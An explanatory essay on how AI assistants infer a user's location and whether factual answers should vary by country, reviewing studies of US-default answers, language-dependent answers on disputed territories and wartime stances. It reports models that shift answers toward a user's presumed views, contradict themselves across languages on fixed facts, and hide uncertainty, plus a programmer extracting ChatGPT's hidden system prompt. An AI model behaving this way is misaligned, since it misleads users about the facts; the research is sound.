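# Should AI assistants change factual answers based on where they think the user is?

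## How an assistant learns the user's location, and which questions depend on it

Like many online services, Google Maps shows different things to people in different countries, and since February 2025 this has included the name of the Gulf of Mexico. President Donald Trump ordered the US government to rename it the Gulf of America, and Google changed its labels once the official US database of place names had the new name. According to Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.*, Maps users in the United States see "Gulf of America", those in Mexico see "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else sees both. In the app, Google determines the user's country from the phone's operating system, which provides information about the SIM card, the mobile network and the locale (the setting for language and regional formats). On the web, Google uses the region chosen in the user's search settings,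 or the device's location if the user hasn't chosen one.

Google applied an existing rule here. Maps already showed "Sea of Japan" to users in Japan, "East Sea" to users in South Korea and both names to everyone else, according to Michigan Public's *Who will call it the Gulf of America?* (2025). Mexican President Claudia Sheinbaum still objected, writing to Google that a country's sovereignty over the sea ends 12 nautical miles from its coast, so the United States could not rename the whole gulf. Fortune's *Mexico says it owns more of the ‘Gulf of America’* (2025) reported that Mexico threatened to sue unless Google restored the old name on Mexico's part of the gulf.

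A map can label a gulf with two names. An AI assistant (a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers questions in written sentences) has less room to do this, because a sentence about a hurricane crossing the gulf needs a name for it. People also ask assistants about matters that maps don't label, such as the voting age or whether a court annulled an election. The answer about the voting age should change with the user's country, but the answer about the court should not. Information about the user's location can influence both answers, though, and a user who sees only one version can't easily tell that someone abroad got another. Developers have begun to write rules for this, such as OpenAI's rule on localization. How much these rules can achieve depends partly on the quality of the assistant's information about the user's location.

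### How location reaches the assistant

A location signal is anything from which an assistant can infer where a user is. Every request over the internet carries one, the IP address, which is the number an internet provider assigns to a device or connection. OpenAI says in *Searching the web with ChatGPT* that it may use this address to estimate the user's country, state or city. If someone in the San Francisco area asks for good restaurants nearby, ChatGPT may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI may share the general area, but not the IP address, with outside search companies. Anthropic says in *Does Claude use my location?* that it makes a similar estimate of the user's city or region, which users can switch off in their privacy dashboard. It also infers the user's country or region to enforce its terms and decide which features to show, and users cannot switch that off. In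 workplace accounts, both administrators and individual members can turn off location for search. OpenAI's help page describes a setting for location sharing but no separate switch for the estimate from the IP address.

The estimate fails in predictable ways. A VPN routes a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, which can make a person in Istanbul appear to be in Amsterdam. Some employers send all their staff's traffic through head office, which can have the same effect. A phone roaming abroad often connects through its home operator, so a German tourist in Thailand may still appear to be in Germany.

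A device can indicate the user's location precisely through satellite positioning or less reliably through its settings. ChatGPT uses device location only if the user turns that on. When a user sends a request through the ChatGPT extension on an Apple device, Apple hides the IP address but passes on the time zone, country, device type and language, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. DuckDuckGo, whose Duck.ai service relays questions to other companies' models, sends the date, time zone and preferred units of measurement, and adds the city only if the user opts in. Users can see and change these settings, but the settings reflect habit as much as location. A Brazilian who has lived in Boston for ten years may still keep the phone in Portuguese with Brazilian formats. A device set to Central European Time could be in Madrid, Warsaw or Belgrade.

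Much of this information ends up in the system prompt, the instructions and data that a service's operator places before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print some of this hidden text, as he shows in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025). One line gave the user's location as the United States, with a warning that this might be wrong if the user had a VPN. The warning is sensible, but it was addressed to the model, so the user would not normally see it. Another line gave the user's local hour.

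Developers who build applications on these models can also set a location by hand. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documents a field called `user_location`, which takes a city, region, country and time zone, and OpenAI offers the same four settings for its own search tool. The location then depends on the developer, who may copy the country from an old sign-up form or leave the field empty. According to OpenAI's documentation, search receives no location when the field is empty. But on the company's developer forum, davidg707 reported in *Models are told the user is in the USA* that models with the search tool receive a US location when the developer has set none, and a reply called this behaviour expected. Both accounts could be right if the default reaches the model but not the search engine. If so, a student in Nairobi using a homework app with a blank location field could get answers meant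 for an American, even though nothing the student sent suggested a US location.

An assistant with memory can also use places mentioned in earlier conversations. ChatGPT stores details from these conversations and may use them when it writes a search query, so a user who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco may get vegan restaurants in San Francisco. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their own data under European privacy law and donated it. A search of the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store" found an explicit request behind only 4% of the entries. ChatGPT had created the rest unprompted. The entries were mostly faithful to what users had written (84% had direct grounding in the conversation), so the bigger worry is that a remembered location may be out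 of date. Willison's hidden profile gave a home town, Half Moon Bay in California, based on conversations from June to October 2024. ChatGPT was still using it the following spring, when it put a "Half Moon Bay" sign into a picture of a dog in a pelican costume. This is a harmless case of location leakage, where a model brings up the user's location in reply to a request that has nothing to do with it. If Willison had moved to another town over the winter, the location would also have been wrong.

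Users can read and delete ChatGPT's saved memories. OpenAI acknowledges that these memories go stale, and it now also shows users a summary of what ChatGPT has gathered from past chats. Depending on the user's settings, Google's AI responses in Search may reflect the general area where the user has searched before, so a search for coffee shops made in Chelsea can affect later results. Google deletes that saved location after 30 days, and users can delete it sooner or turn the history off. The location sources Google lists for Gemini include the general area from the device, the IP address, and any home or work address in the user's account. A saved home address helps when the user wants directions home, but is misleading if they are on a six-month posting abroad.

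An assistant can see what language a question is in whatever the user's privacy settings, but language is a poor guide to country. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages for *INCLUDE-2.0*, with Spanish questions from 20 countries and Arabic ones from eight. They point out that for such languages the wording cannot determine which answer is correct. If a user asks in Spanish whether a 16-year-old can vote, the answer is yes in Argentina and no in Mexico. Migration makes language even less reliable, since a question in Turkish may well come from Berlin.

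The last signal is the user's own remarks, which people control more than any other. "I'm in Lagos until Friday" is about the best location information an assistant can get, but many remarks are less clear. "As a Canadian" states a nationality and may come from someone in Lisbon, while "we're moving to Japan" names a place where the user doesn't live yet.

Remarks of this kind can also lead to sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer toward what it takes the user to believe or want. Dash and colleagues name sycophancy among the weaknesses that personalised assistants may aggravate. In the simplest case, the user states an opinion and the model agrees with it. A model could also infer opinions from a user's location. If a user mentions living in Moscow but says nothing about politics, the model could still guess their views from the city and soften its account of the war in Ukraine to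 match. The guess may be wrong about that person, and the account would be worse even if the guess were right.

### Which questions depend on place

Knowing the user's country helps with some questions and is irrelevant to others. It is useful to separate four kinds.

The correct answer to a place-dependent question differs by country or region because the question implicitly refers to the user's own place. The answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain, and the answer to "How old do I have to be to vote?" is 18 in the United States and 16 in Austria. Even the exact location of the user's phone is not always enough to answer such questions, because "the user's place" can mean where they are, where they live or where they are a citizen. A 19-year-old American studying in London can buy a beer there, since drinking laws depend on where the buyer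 is, but votes in American elections under American rules. Speed limits also depend on where the user is, while income tax depends mainly on where they live.

A fixed-fact question has one correct answer wherever the user asks it, even if it concerns a particular country. For example, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election, and that is as true in Moscow or Washington as in Bucharest. A user in Peru who asks for the legal drinking age in Japan should get the same answer as a user in Osaka, which is 20, because the question names the country.

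A contested-status question is one on which governments officially disagree, such as whether Kosovo is an independent state or whether Taiwan is part of China. The existence of the disagreement and each government's position do not depend on the user's location, so a user anywhere can learn that Serbia does not recognise Kosovo.

A naming question is about what to call something whose official name differs between countries, such as the Gulf of Mexico or the Sea of Japan. These names often involve a claim, which is why governments write letters about them. But some don't, such as the names for the river on the US-Mexico border, which Americans call the Rio Grande and Mexicans call the Río Bravo. David Rain, a geographer, told NPR in an article republished by Michigan Public that he worries names will lose their meaning if they change with the reader's location.

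In INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues classify questions in a related way, by the knowledge required, to find out whether a model fails on a question because it handles the language badly or because it lacks the regional knowledge. Region-agnostic questions, such as those in mathematics and physics, do not depend on place. Region-conditional questions could plausibly be asked in several regions and have different correct answers because the local rules differ, as with speed limits and professional licences. Region-anchored questions concern a particular region but have one fixed answer that international sources record, such as a capital city or a major treaty. Region-embedded questions, typically about subjects such as traditional instruments and vernacular cooking, also have one fixed answer, but it appears mainly in local-language or specialist sources.

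The important distinction here is between region-conditional questions, whose answers depend on the user's location, and the two categories of question that are about a region but have a fixed answer. A question can be entirely about Ghana and still have an answer that should be the same for users in Accra and Oslo. The difference between "anchored" and "embedded" questions also matters, because a model may be able to retrieve a fact about a local musician in Twi but not in English. Users asking in those two languages will then get different answers although the model has not adjusted for location, and an observer could mistake the gap in knowledge for a decision to localise.

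The region-conditional category is broader than the place-dependent question. Romanou and colleagues count a question about a named country's law as region-conditional, so a question about the drinking age in Japan would be grouped with one that names no country. The category also includes historical interpretations, religious and political positions, and disputed events, on the ground that the accepted answer may vary between national curricula. This rule is reasonable for marking exams, where the aim is to match the exam board's answer, but it would be a bad rule for an assistant. Although speed limits differ between countries, whether a past event happened does not depend on the local syllabus. Romanou and colleagues themselves warn that scoring one answer as correct for a whole region can present a single authority's view as fact.

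Sorting the questions is also difficult in practice. Romanou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.5, label the questions, then asked two human experts to label a sample of 100 independently. The experts worked from the same written definitions but agreed on only 76. On average, the model's label matched a given expert's about 80% of the time. An assistant that has to decide whether a question depends on place while answering it will therefore sometimes get it wrong too.

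### Crimea as an example

Each question belongs to one kind, but a single topic can raise questions of all four kinds. Crimea, the Black Sea peninsula that Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014 and has governed since, is an example.

| Question | Kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can my company import wine from Crimea? | Place-dependent | The European Union banned imports from Crimea in 2014, with a narrow exception for goods that Ukraine certifies. India imposed no such ban. |
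| How did the UN General Assembly vote in March 2014 on Ukraine's territorial integrity? | Fixed-fact | 100 states in favour, 11 against, 58 abstaining |
| Which country does Crimea belong to? | Contested-status | Ukraine, in the view of Kyiv and most other governments; Russia, in the view of Moscow |
| What is the region's official name? | Naming | "Autonomous Republic of Crimea" in Ukrainian law, "Republic of Crimea" in Russian law |

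Small changes in wording can move a question from one row to another. "Which country governs Crimea in practice?" is a fixed-fact question, although it closely resembles the one about ownership. "When did Crimea rejoin Russia?" asks for a date but assumes Moscow's position on the region's status, and an assistant that supplies only the date accepts that assumption. The naming question isn't neutral either, because each official name places the region within one state's constitution.

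Real requests also mix these kinds of question. If a user in Warsaw asks about a holiday in Yalta, on the Crimean coast, a good answer would include the Polish government's travel advice, an account of recent attacks on the peninsula, and the name of the country Yalta is in. The travel advice should change if the user were in Delhi, but the account of the attacks should not. People disagree about whether the name of the country should change.

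## Tests of questions whose correct answer depends on place

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer to a place-dependent question is wrong for every user whose country has a different rule. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a magazine report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI-generated advice in the 2026 tax season because it applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

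A model can make this mistake because it doesn't have the user's location, or because it gets the local rule wrong even when it does. Researchers have tested both causes.

### Questions that name no country

For *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 short questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "What is the national emergency phone number?" Annotators translated them into 12 languages and looked up the correct answer for each country where many people speak the language, giving 49 language-country pairs, 20 of them for Spanish. The team then tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each prompt contained only the question, so its language was the only location signal. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the responses, and human checkers agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 80.

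On average across the 11 languages other than English, half of the responses included the US answer. Some of these matches are coincidences, because the correct local answer is the same as the US one. For example, the answer key gives Indonesia's drinking age as 21, as in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian is counted as right. In the key, 26% of the local answers match the US answer, so the US answer appeared 24 percentage points more often than it would have if every response had given only the local answer. This excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, to 42 points for xAI's Grok 4.

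The most common pattern, in 17.5% of responses, was a correct local answer with the US one added, so not all of that quarter were wrong. When the researchers asked in Korean for "my international phone code", one model listed the codes for South Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan, so someone in Seoul could still find the right one. In another 8.7% of responses, the model gave an answer that is correct in the United States and in only some of the countries where the question's language is spoken. For example, 911 is the emergency number in Mexico, but the number in Spain is 112. Only 6.5% of responses replaced the local answer with the American one, as when a model was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed and gave the date of the US Constitution.

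The 24-point figure also makes a model that lists five countries more likely to look biased than a model that names one, because it compares the chance that a whole response contains the US answer with the chance that a single local answer matches the US answer. This affects one of the study's main findings. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. The tuned versions spread their answers more evenly among the countries that share a language, but they also included the US answer more often. That increase closely tracked the number of answers they gave per question (a correlation of 0.95). Part of the correlation arises because longer lists have more room for the US answer. Still, there is no special reason to include the United States in a list for Korean or Italian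 speakers, so some real preference for it probably remains.

Within a language, the models favoured large countries. Their Spanish answers matched Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States more often than they would under an even split, and Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. Their French answers favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. An even split is an odd standard, because Mexico has more than ten times as many people as Honduras, and a model that has to guess where an unknown Spanish speaker lives should guess Mexico. But that guess gives Hondurans an answer for the wrong country every time they ask.

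The 44-question test is small and includes questions that people rarely ask chatbots, such as the shape of a stop sign. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined how three current models responded to English queries that real users had sent to chatbots between 2023 and 2025. The four most common faults were a default US perspective, sycophancy, encouraging users to rely too much on the model, and poor handling of vulnerable people. Web search did not consistently improve the responses. The US default therefore also appears with ordinary queries, at least in English.

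### The country that comes with the language

Wang and Suresh found that the language of a prompt often determined whose rules a model described when asked about public institutions, such as taxes, pensions and labour law, so the US was not always the default. They wrote 60 prompts that named no country, in English and Chinese versions, and gave them to seven models, four from US developers and three from Chinese ones. They ran each version with no system prompt, with one telling the model to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and with one telling it to give only a single best answer, which produced 2,520 responses in total. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each response mainly used, without seeing which model had written it.

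The table gives the share of responses that applied US rules to prompts in English and China's rules to prompts in Chinese.

| Models and language | No system prompt | "Helpful assistant" | One answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-built, English: US rules | 29% | 30% | 70% |
| Chinese-built, English: US rules | 16% | 19% | 81% |
| US-built, Chinese: China's rules | 43% | 45% | 59% |
| Chinese-built, Chinese: China's rules | 62% | 46% | 46% |

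Without a system prompt, most responses to English prompts compared several countries or stayed general. Even then, among the English responses from US-built models that settled on one country, 96% chose the United States. When system prompts told the models to give one answer, without indicating where the user was, 74.5% of all responses to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts used China's. Such an instruction can remove comparisons and general remarks, but it doesn't help the model pick the right country, so the model falls back on the country the language suggests.

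The effect of the instruction was less uniform in Chinese. Chinese-built models applied China's rules less often when told to give one answer than with no system prompt, and nearly half of their responses became general descriptions that fitted no particular country. Under every system prompt, all seven models still used China's rules more often in Chinese and US rules more often in English.

One of the prompts was "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and Wang and Suresh point out that a model might describe the US system to someone in Germany without saying so. The problem is easiest to see when a user's language and country don't match. Suppose a Chinese engineer in Munich hears that their job will end next month, and asks an assistant about unemployment insurance in Chinese. German law gives them three days to register as a jobseeker, and they can lose a week of benefit if they register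 late. An answer based on China's rules could be accurate about China, but it would describe the wrong fund and qualifying conditions and leave out the deadline, so the engineer could lose that week of benefit.

Across all 60 topics, with no system prompt, about half of the responses to Chinese prompts applied China's rules. If the engineer switched to English, the risk of getting Chinese rules would fall sharply, but about a quarter of the responses to English prompts applied US rules, which don't apply in Munich either. In either language, less than 2% of responses settled on any third country. The engineer's best hope would be a response that covered several countries and included Germany, or one that asked where they lived. Asking in German might also work, but Wang and Suresh didn't test it, and a recent immigrant may not speak it well enough.

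A real assistant might do better because it might have a location signal, such as an IP address in Munich, which Wang and Suresh deliberately left out. Their prompts were also bare noun phrases, which may produce more encyclopedic answers than a worried person's question would. A second annotator checked 150 of the labels and agreed with 83% of them, a respectable rate for this kind of judgement. The study can't show whether the defaults come from the training text, later tuning or hidden instructions from the companies. It also didn't test whether users noticed when an answer was for the wrong country.

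### Guessing, asking or listing

When the location is missing, an assistant can guess a country, ask the user, or answer for several places.

Guessing the user's country is fast, and a good guess is all that many users want. The tests above show that the guess is poor when language is the only evidence. Naming the assumed country in the first line, as Wang and Suresh recommend, can make guessing much safer. A Canadian who reads "Under US federal tax rules" knows to ask again, but might not after reading "You can deduct". None of these studies measured how often readers act on such a label, and some may skip it.

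An assistant can avoid answering for the wrong country by asking which one the user means, but models seldom ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some were ambiguous about place, such as "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when told to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask. Assistants that search the web may have the same problem, since finding a page about one country's rules may make the question look settled.

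Su and Cardie suspect that training teaches models to hide uncertainty by rewarding answers that raters find useful, but they did not test this explanation. Their models were also old by late 2026 (the newest was GPT-4.1). Many of them were too quick to call clear questions ambiguous, so a model that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would annoy people. Newer models still struggle to ask good clarifying questions. *LexPilot* (2026) tested them on Chinese civil-law consultations that left out essential details, and instructed them to ask for clarification. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, had two rounds to ask one relevant question that the client could answer, and failed in 26% of cases. The missing details were facts of the case, which are harder to identify than a missing country.

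Listing answers for several countries saves the user a follow-up message, and some models already do it often. In Wang and Suresh's audit, 61% of the Chinese-built models' responses to English prompts named several countries when there was no system prompt. But the choice of countries can be poor. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that the United States tends to be included whether or not it is relevant. A user from a small country may find every answer except their own. Long lists are also tiring to read, which is a bigger problem when they describe pension systems than when they give phone codes.

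The right choice probably depends on how long the answer is and how much harm a mistake could do. Someone who needs an emergency number shouldn't have to answer a question first, and three or four numbers with country names fit on one line. For the drinking age, a guess with the country stated is usually enough. The assistant should ask the engineer in Munich which country's law applies, because the rules are long, the deadline is short and the engineer can reply in one word. Wang and Suresh take a similar view of law, tax and welfare questions, but acknowledge that asking users for clarification often would burden the newcomers and international students they most want to help.

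### When the assistant knows the place

Asking users where they are is only worthwhile if the model then uses the reply. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether models learn to use this information better when their training text says where it came from. They trained small language models from scratch on English-language news. For some models, each article began with its web address, country and continent. The others were trained on the same articles without these lines.

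The test used 1,700 multiple-choice questions, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", whose correct answers differ between two countries. The researchers posed each question as a pair, supplying one country and then the other, and a model passed only if it rated the right answer above the other country's answer both times. This is a good design because a model that always gives the US answer can look accurate on American questions but can't pass a pair. Models with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) passed 24.1% of the pairs if trained with location data and 21.4% if trained without it. For models with 1 billion parameters, the rates were 7.8% and 6.0%.

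The training helped only a little, and even the best model failed three-quarters of the pairs. Tripling the model's size made a much bigger difference. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that, at the larger size, the trained model scored 9.2 points higher on the ambiguous questions than a model with no location data in training or in the prompt. Part of that gain comes from telling the model which country the question is about. In further experiments, which measured how well the models predicted news text, the web address alone provided most of the benefit, and location labels couldn't make up for leaving a continent out of the training data. The largest models in the study are very small by commercial standards, and nobody knows yet whether this training would still help at full scale.

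Mor-Lan and colleagues tested full-sized models with the country supplied, using prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that got more than 70% of these right, US answers tended to make up a larger share of the more accurate models' errors. This suggests that defaulting to the US is one of the last errors to disappear. More accurate models don't necessarily give more wrong US answers, though, because they make fewer errors overall.

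A model may also lack the local knowledge it needs. For *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit, removed any clues to their origin, and asked about each as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. One involved a tenant still waiting for a deposit 45 days after the lease ended. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had to answer, cite the specific section of a law and summarise it. The team ran every prompt ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two lawyers then looked up the 900 citations.

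Errors appeared in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some were trivial, such as a reference that was one subsection out. The gap is wider for major errors alone, at 24% for Los Angeles and 46% for Sydney. Only 0.5% of responses cited a completely invented law. Usually the law existed, but the cited section did not, or it contained something else. This is harder for a layperson to catch than an invented law, because a quick search confirms that the act is real.

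The Sydney results suggest a reason for the differences. The models cited Australia's national employment law, the Fair Work Act, 33 times and made errors in 39% of those responses. They cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, which applies only in that state, 32 times and were wrong every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that smaller jurisdictions generate less text for models to learn from, though they could not check this without access to the training data. If they are right, error rates would be higher in places that are smaller than Sydney or have less online text in the local language. The models date from late 2024 and answered from memory, so an assistant with web search should now do better on all three cities. Variation across the ten runs was a useful warning sign, since responses that varied more were much more likely to contain errors.

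Web search has not solved the problem for election rules. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models in June 2026 with search switched on. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the results for ten US states. The test used 15 ordinary voter questions per state in English and Spanish, plus five leading questions built on false or disputed claims. Nearly every question named the state, as in "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Arizona?", so the models rarely had to guess the location.

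In English, 71% of the answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were unclear or left out something a voter would need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark worst, at 61%. Many of the errors came from recent changes in the law. Arizona used to give voters five business days after a federal election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but for 2026 the limit is five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. Voters who relied on it for the November election could have waited until Tuesday the 10th and missed the actual deadline, Sunday the 8th.

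Such errors are a reason for assistants to link to the local authority even when the answer looks certain. The States United Democracy Center, a US group that works on elections, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and legal disputes, so the results probably overstate the nationwide error rate. They also ran each question only once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. Small differences between models or states therefore mean little. The difference between languages is larger, and all six models did worse in Spanish, where only 55% of answers were accurate and complete. Most of the drop came from missing details, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. On the simple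 question of whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 77% in English to 42% in Spanish, although the law is the same regardless of the voter's language.

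## Experiments that change only the language of the question

In the voter tests, assistants gave worse answers about the same state laws in Spanish than in English. Researchers usually look for such differences with a language swap, in which they ask the same question in several languages and change nothing else. A different answer in Korean may reflect a sensible guess about where the user lives if the question is place-dependent, but two contradictory answers to a fixed-fact question can't both be right. Much of this research concerns disputes between countries, on which speakers of the two languages often disagree too.

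### Disputed territories

Ceuta is a Spanish city on the coast of North Africa that Morocco also claims. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) gives the example of a language model that assigned the city to Spain when asked in Spanish or English, but to Morocco when asked in Arabic.

They built a dataset called BorderLines to find out how common this is. It covers 251 pieces of land from a Wikipedia list of territorial disputes. For each one, they wrote a multiple-choice question, such as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?", and translated it into the main language of every claimant. Including an English version of each for comparison, the dataset has 726 questions in 49 languages. A machine translator might write "land" in one question and "region" in the next, so they translated the sentence only once per language, with blanks for the names,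 then filled in the names. This kept the wording consistent within each language but introduced some grammatical errors.

The Wikipedia list names a single controlling country for 161 of the territories. For these, an answer scores 100 if it names the controller and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be the average score for questions in the controller's own language, and N the average for questions in the other claimants' languages. The main measure of bias is the relative gap between them:

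Gap = 100 × (C − N) ÷ N

A model that names the same country in every language has a gap of zero. The formula divides by N, so it makes models that do badly in the other claimants' languages look especially biased. A difference of 20 points gives a gap of 25 if N is 80, but 100 if N is 20.

A second measure ignores who controls the territory and compares each answer with every other:

Consistency = 100 × (pairs of answers that name the same country) ÷ (all pairs of answers)

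Of the three pairs of answers about Ceuta, only the Spanish and English pair agrees, so the consistency score is 33. This measure also works for the 90 territories that have no single controller. It does not measure accuracy, since a model that always answered that Ceuta belongs to Morocco would score 100.

None of the models came close to full consistency. The gap was 115 for the smallest version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, 17 for the largest version of GPT-3, and 21.6 for GPT-4, the strongest model in the study. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Li and colleagues read GPT-4's choices from its written answers but inferred the other models' choices from the probabilities those models assigned to each country.

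Li and colleagues also tried to change GPT-4's gap with different instructions. The plain version told it to be concise and always pick one claimant. Two others also told it how to begin its answer, one with "As a UN peacekeeper" and the other with "As a citizen of" the country whose language the question used.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Controller's language (C) | Other claimants' languages (N) | Gap |
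|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.9 | 63.2 | 21.6 |
| UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10.2 |
| Citizen of a claimant country | 80.6 | 60.3 | 33.8 |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the gap, but mostly by making GPT-4 name the controller more often in the other claimants' languages. That shift favours whoever holds the land, so it isn't neutral. The instruction also made GPT-4 less consistent about territories with no single controller, where its score fell from 65.6 to 56.3. It helped with Crimea, where GPT-4 had chosen Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian but chose Ukraine in both as a peacekeeper. It made answers about the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria, less consistent. GPT-4 had chosen Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it switched to Syria in Arabic only.

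A further instruction, to state the territory's main religion and language before choosing, left GPT-4's gap almost unchanged, at 21.5. For the Golan Heights, GPT-4 reasoned in Hebrew that the population was Jewish and Hebrew-speaking, so the land belonged to Israel. In Arabic it reasoned that the population was Muslim and Arabic-speaking, so the land belonged to Syria. The population is roughly half Israeli and half Arab (mostly Druze). Reasoning first doesn't help much if the language also changes the facts the model starts from.

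BorderLines' main weakness is that it forces a choice on contested-status questions, where a good answer would describe both claims. GPT-4 often did some of this anyway. Asked about Crimea in Russian, it named Russia but added that the peninsula is internationally recognised as Ukrainian. Asked in Ukrainian, it named Ukraine and mentioned the illegal annexation. Readers of either answer would have learned of the dispute, but the scoring treats the two as opposites.

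### Judgements about wars and disputes

The models in BorderLines are long out of date, but newer models' answers also change with the language. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, using ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Each pair has a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian version. In one pair, the first statement assigns substantial responsibility for the war to NATO's expansion, and the second assigns it to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model scored its agreement with every statement ten times in every language, for a total of 67,200 scores.

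Chupilkin subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The score ranges from −100, for a model that fully accepts Ukraine's side and fully rejects Russia's, to 100 for the reverse. A model that agreed equally with both sides would score 0.

The three models' average score was negative in all 112 languages, which means that on average they leaned towards Ukraine, even in Russian. Scores ranged from −70.49 in Ukrainian to −27.31 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The score was −44.97 in Russian, −53.87 in Swedish and −42.72 in Mandarin.

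The 25-point difference between Ukrainian and Russian arises mostly because Ukrainian's score is unusual. When Chupilkin gave each country the average score of its official languages, the mean across countries was −47.92. Russian is 3 points from that figure, while Ukrainian is more than 22 points away. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that the models repeat Moscow's views to Russian speakers.

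Chupilkin also correlated the country scores with public opinion and government policy. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship. Among 41 donor countries, the correlation with aid to Ukraine as a share of GDP was −0.71, so countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian scores tended to give more. Among 35 countries with survey data, the correlation with favourable views of Russia was 0.57. Across 183 countries, the correlation with votes on six UN General Assembly resolutions on the war was 0.38, with a vote against counted as 1, an abstention as 0.5 and a vote in favour as 0. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about half for aid but only about 15% for UN votes.

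Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the models' training text, and cites an audit by Waight and colleagues on state media, but did not trace any particular text. Another possibility is that models give less decisive scores in languages they understand poorly, which would pull the results towards zero and make those languages look more favourable to Russia. Sango and many other languages of Africa and Asia have very little text online, and governments in those regions were also less likely to back Ukraine at the UN. Poor comprehension could therefore produce part of the correlation, but it can't easily explain the 11-point difference between Swedish and Mandarin, since models have plenty of text in both.

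Most of the 20 statements are judgements, such as whether sanctions are justified or what a fair peace would require. A few are closer to questions of fact, such as whether Western weapons have prolonged the war, but none has an answer that a user could look up. The experiment therefore shows that the models' opinions shift with language, but not whether their factual answers do. The models also replied with scores, and a difference of a few points might not be noticeable in an ordinary written answer.

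Larger reversals can appear when a model has to take sides. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues. Seven of the issues were disputes between countries with different languages, such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Aegean islands, and seven of the models could answer in both countries' languages. Of the 49 pairings of a model with a dispute, 18 (36.7%) showed the model reversing its position between the two languages. GPT-4o-mini, for example, backed Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

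Some of these reversals may have little to do with language. Alali and colleagues took the majority answer across three wordings of each question, but they ran each wording only once, at a setting that makes responses more random. Every model changed its position on at least one issue when only the English wording changed. The study also doesn't report how often a model contradicts itself when given the identical prompt again, and one would need to subtract that rate to know how much the language itself matters.

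Across all nine models and 24 issues, 118 of 216 positions stayed the same under every variation the researchers tried, including new wordings, opposing arguments and other languages. No variation changed any model's position that Palestinians are oppressed or that the blockade of Qatar by its neighbours was unjustified.

The model's own background can matter more than the language of the question. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested models on four East Asian disputes, three of them involving South Korea. When Bllossom, a small Korean model, had to choose between the two countries in those three disputes, it chose Korea's side in 11 of 12 answers, although only three of the questions were in Korean. A small Chinese model favored China less consistently. It supported China's claim to the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo when asked in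 Chinese and Korean, but Korea's claim when asked in Japanese.

Kim and Kim contrast these disputes with 70 "factual" questions about "your country", such as "What is your country's international dialing code?" The language of the question usually affected the answers more than the model's origin did. Because the correct answers depend on the country, this part of the study doesn't show that models' answers about fixed facts change with language.

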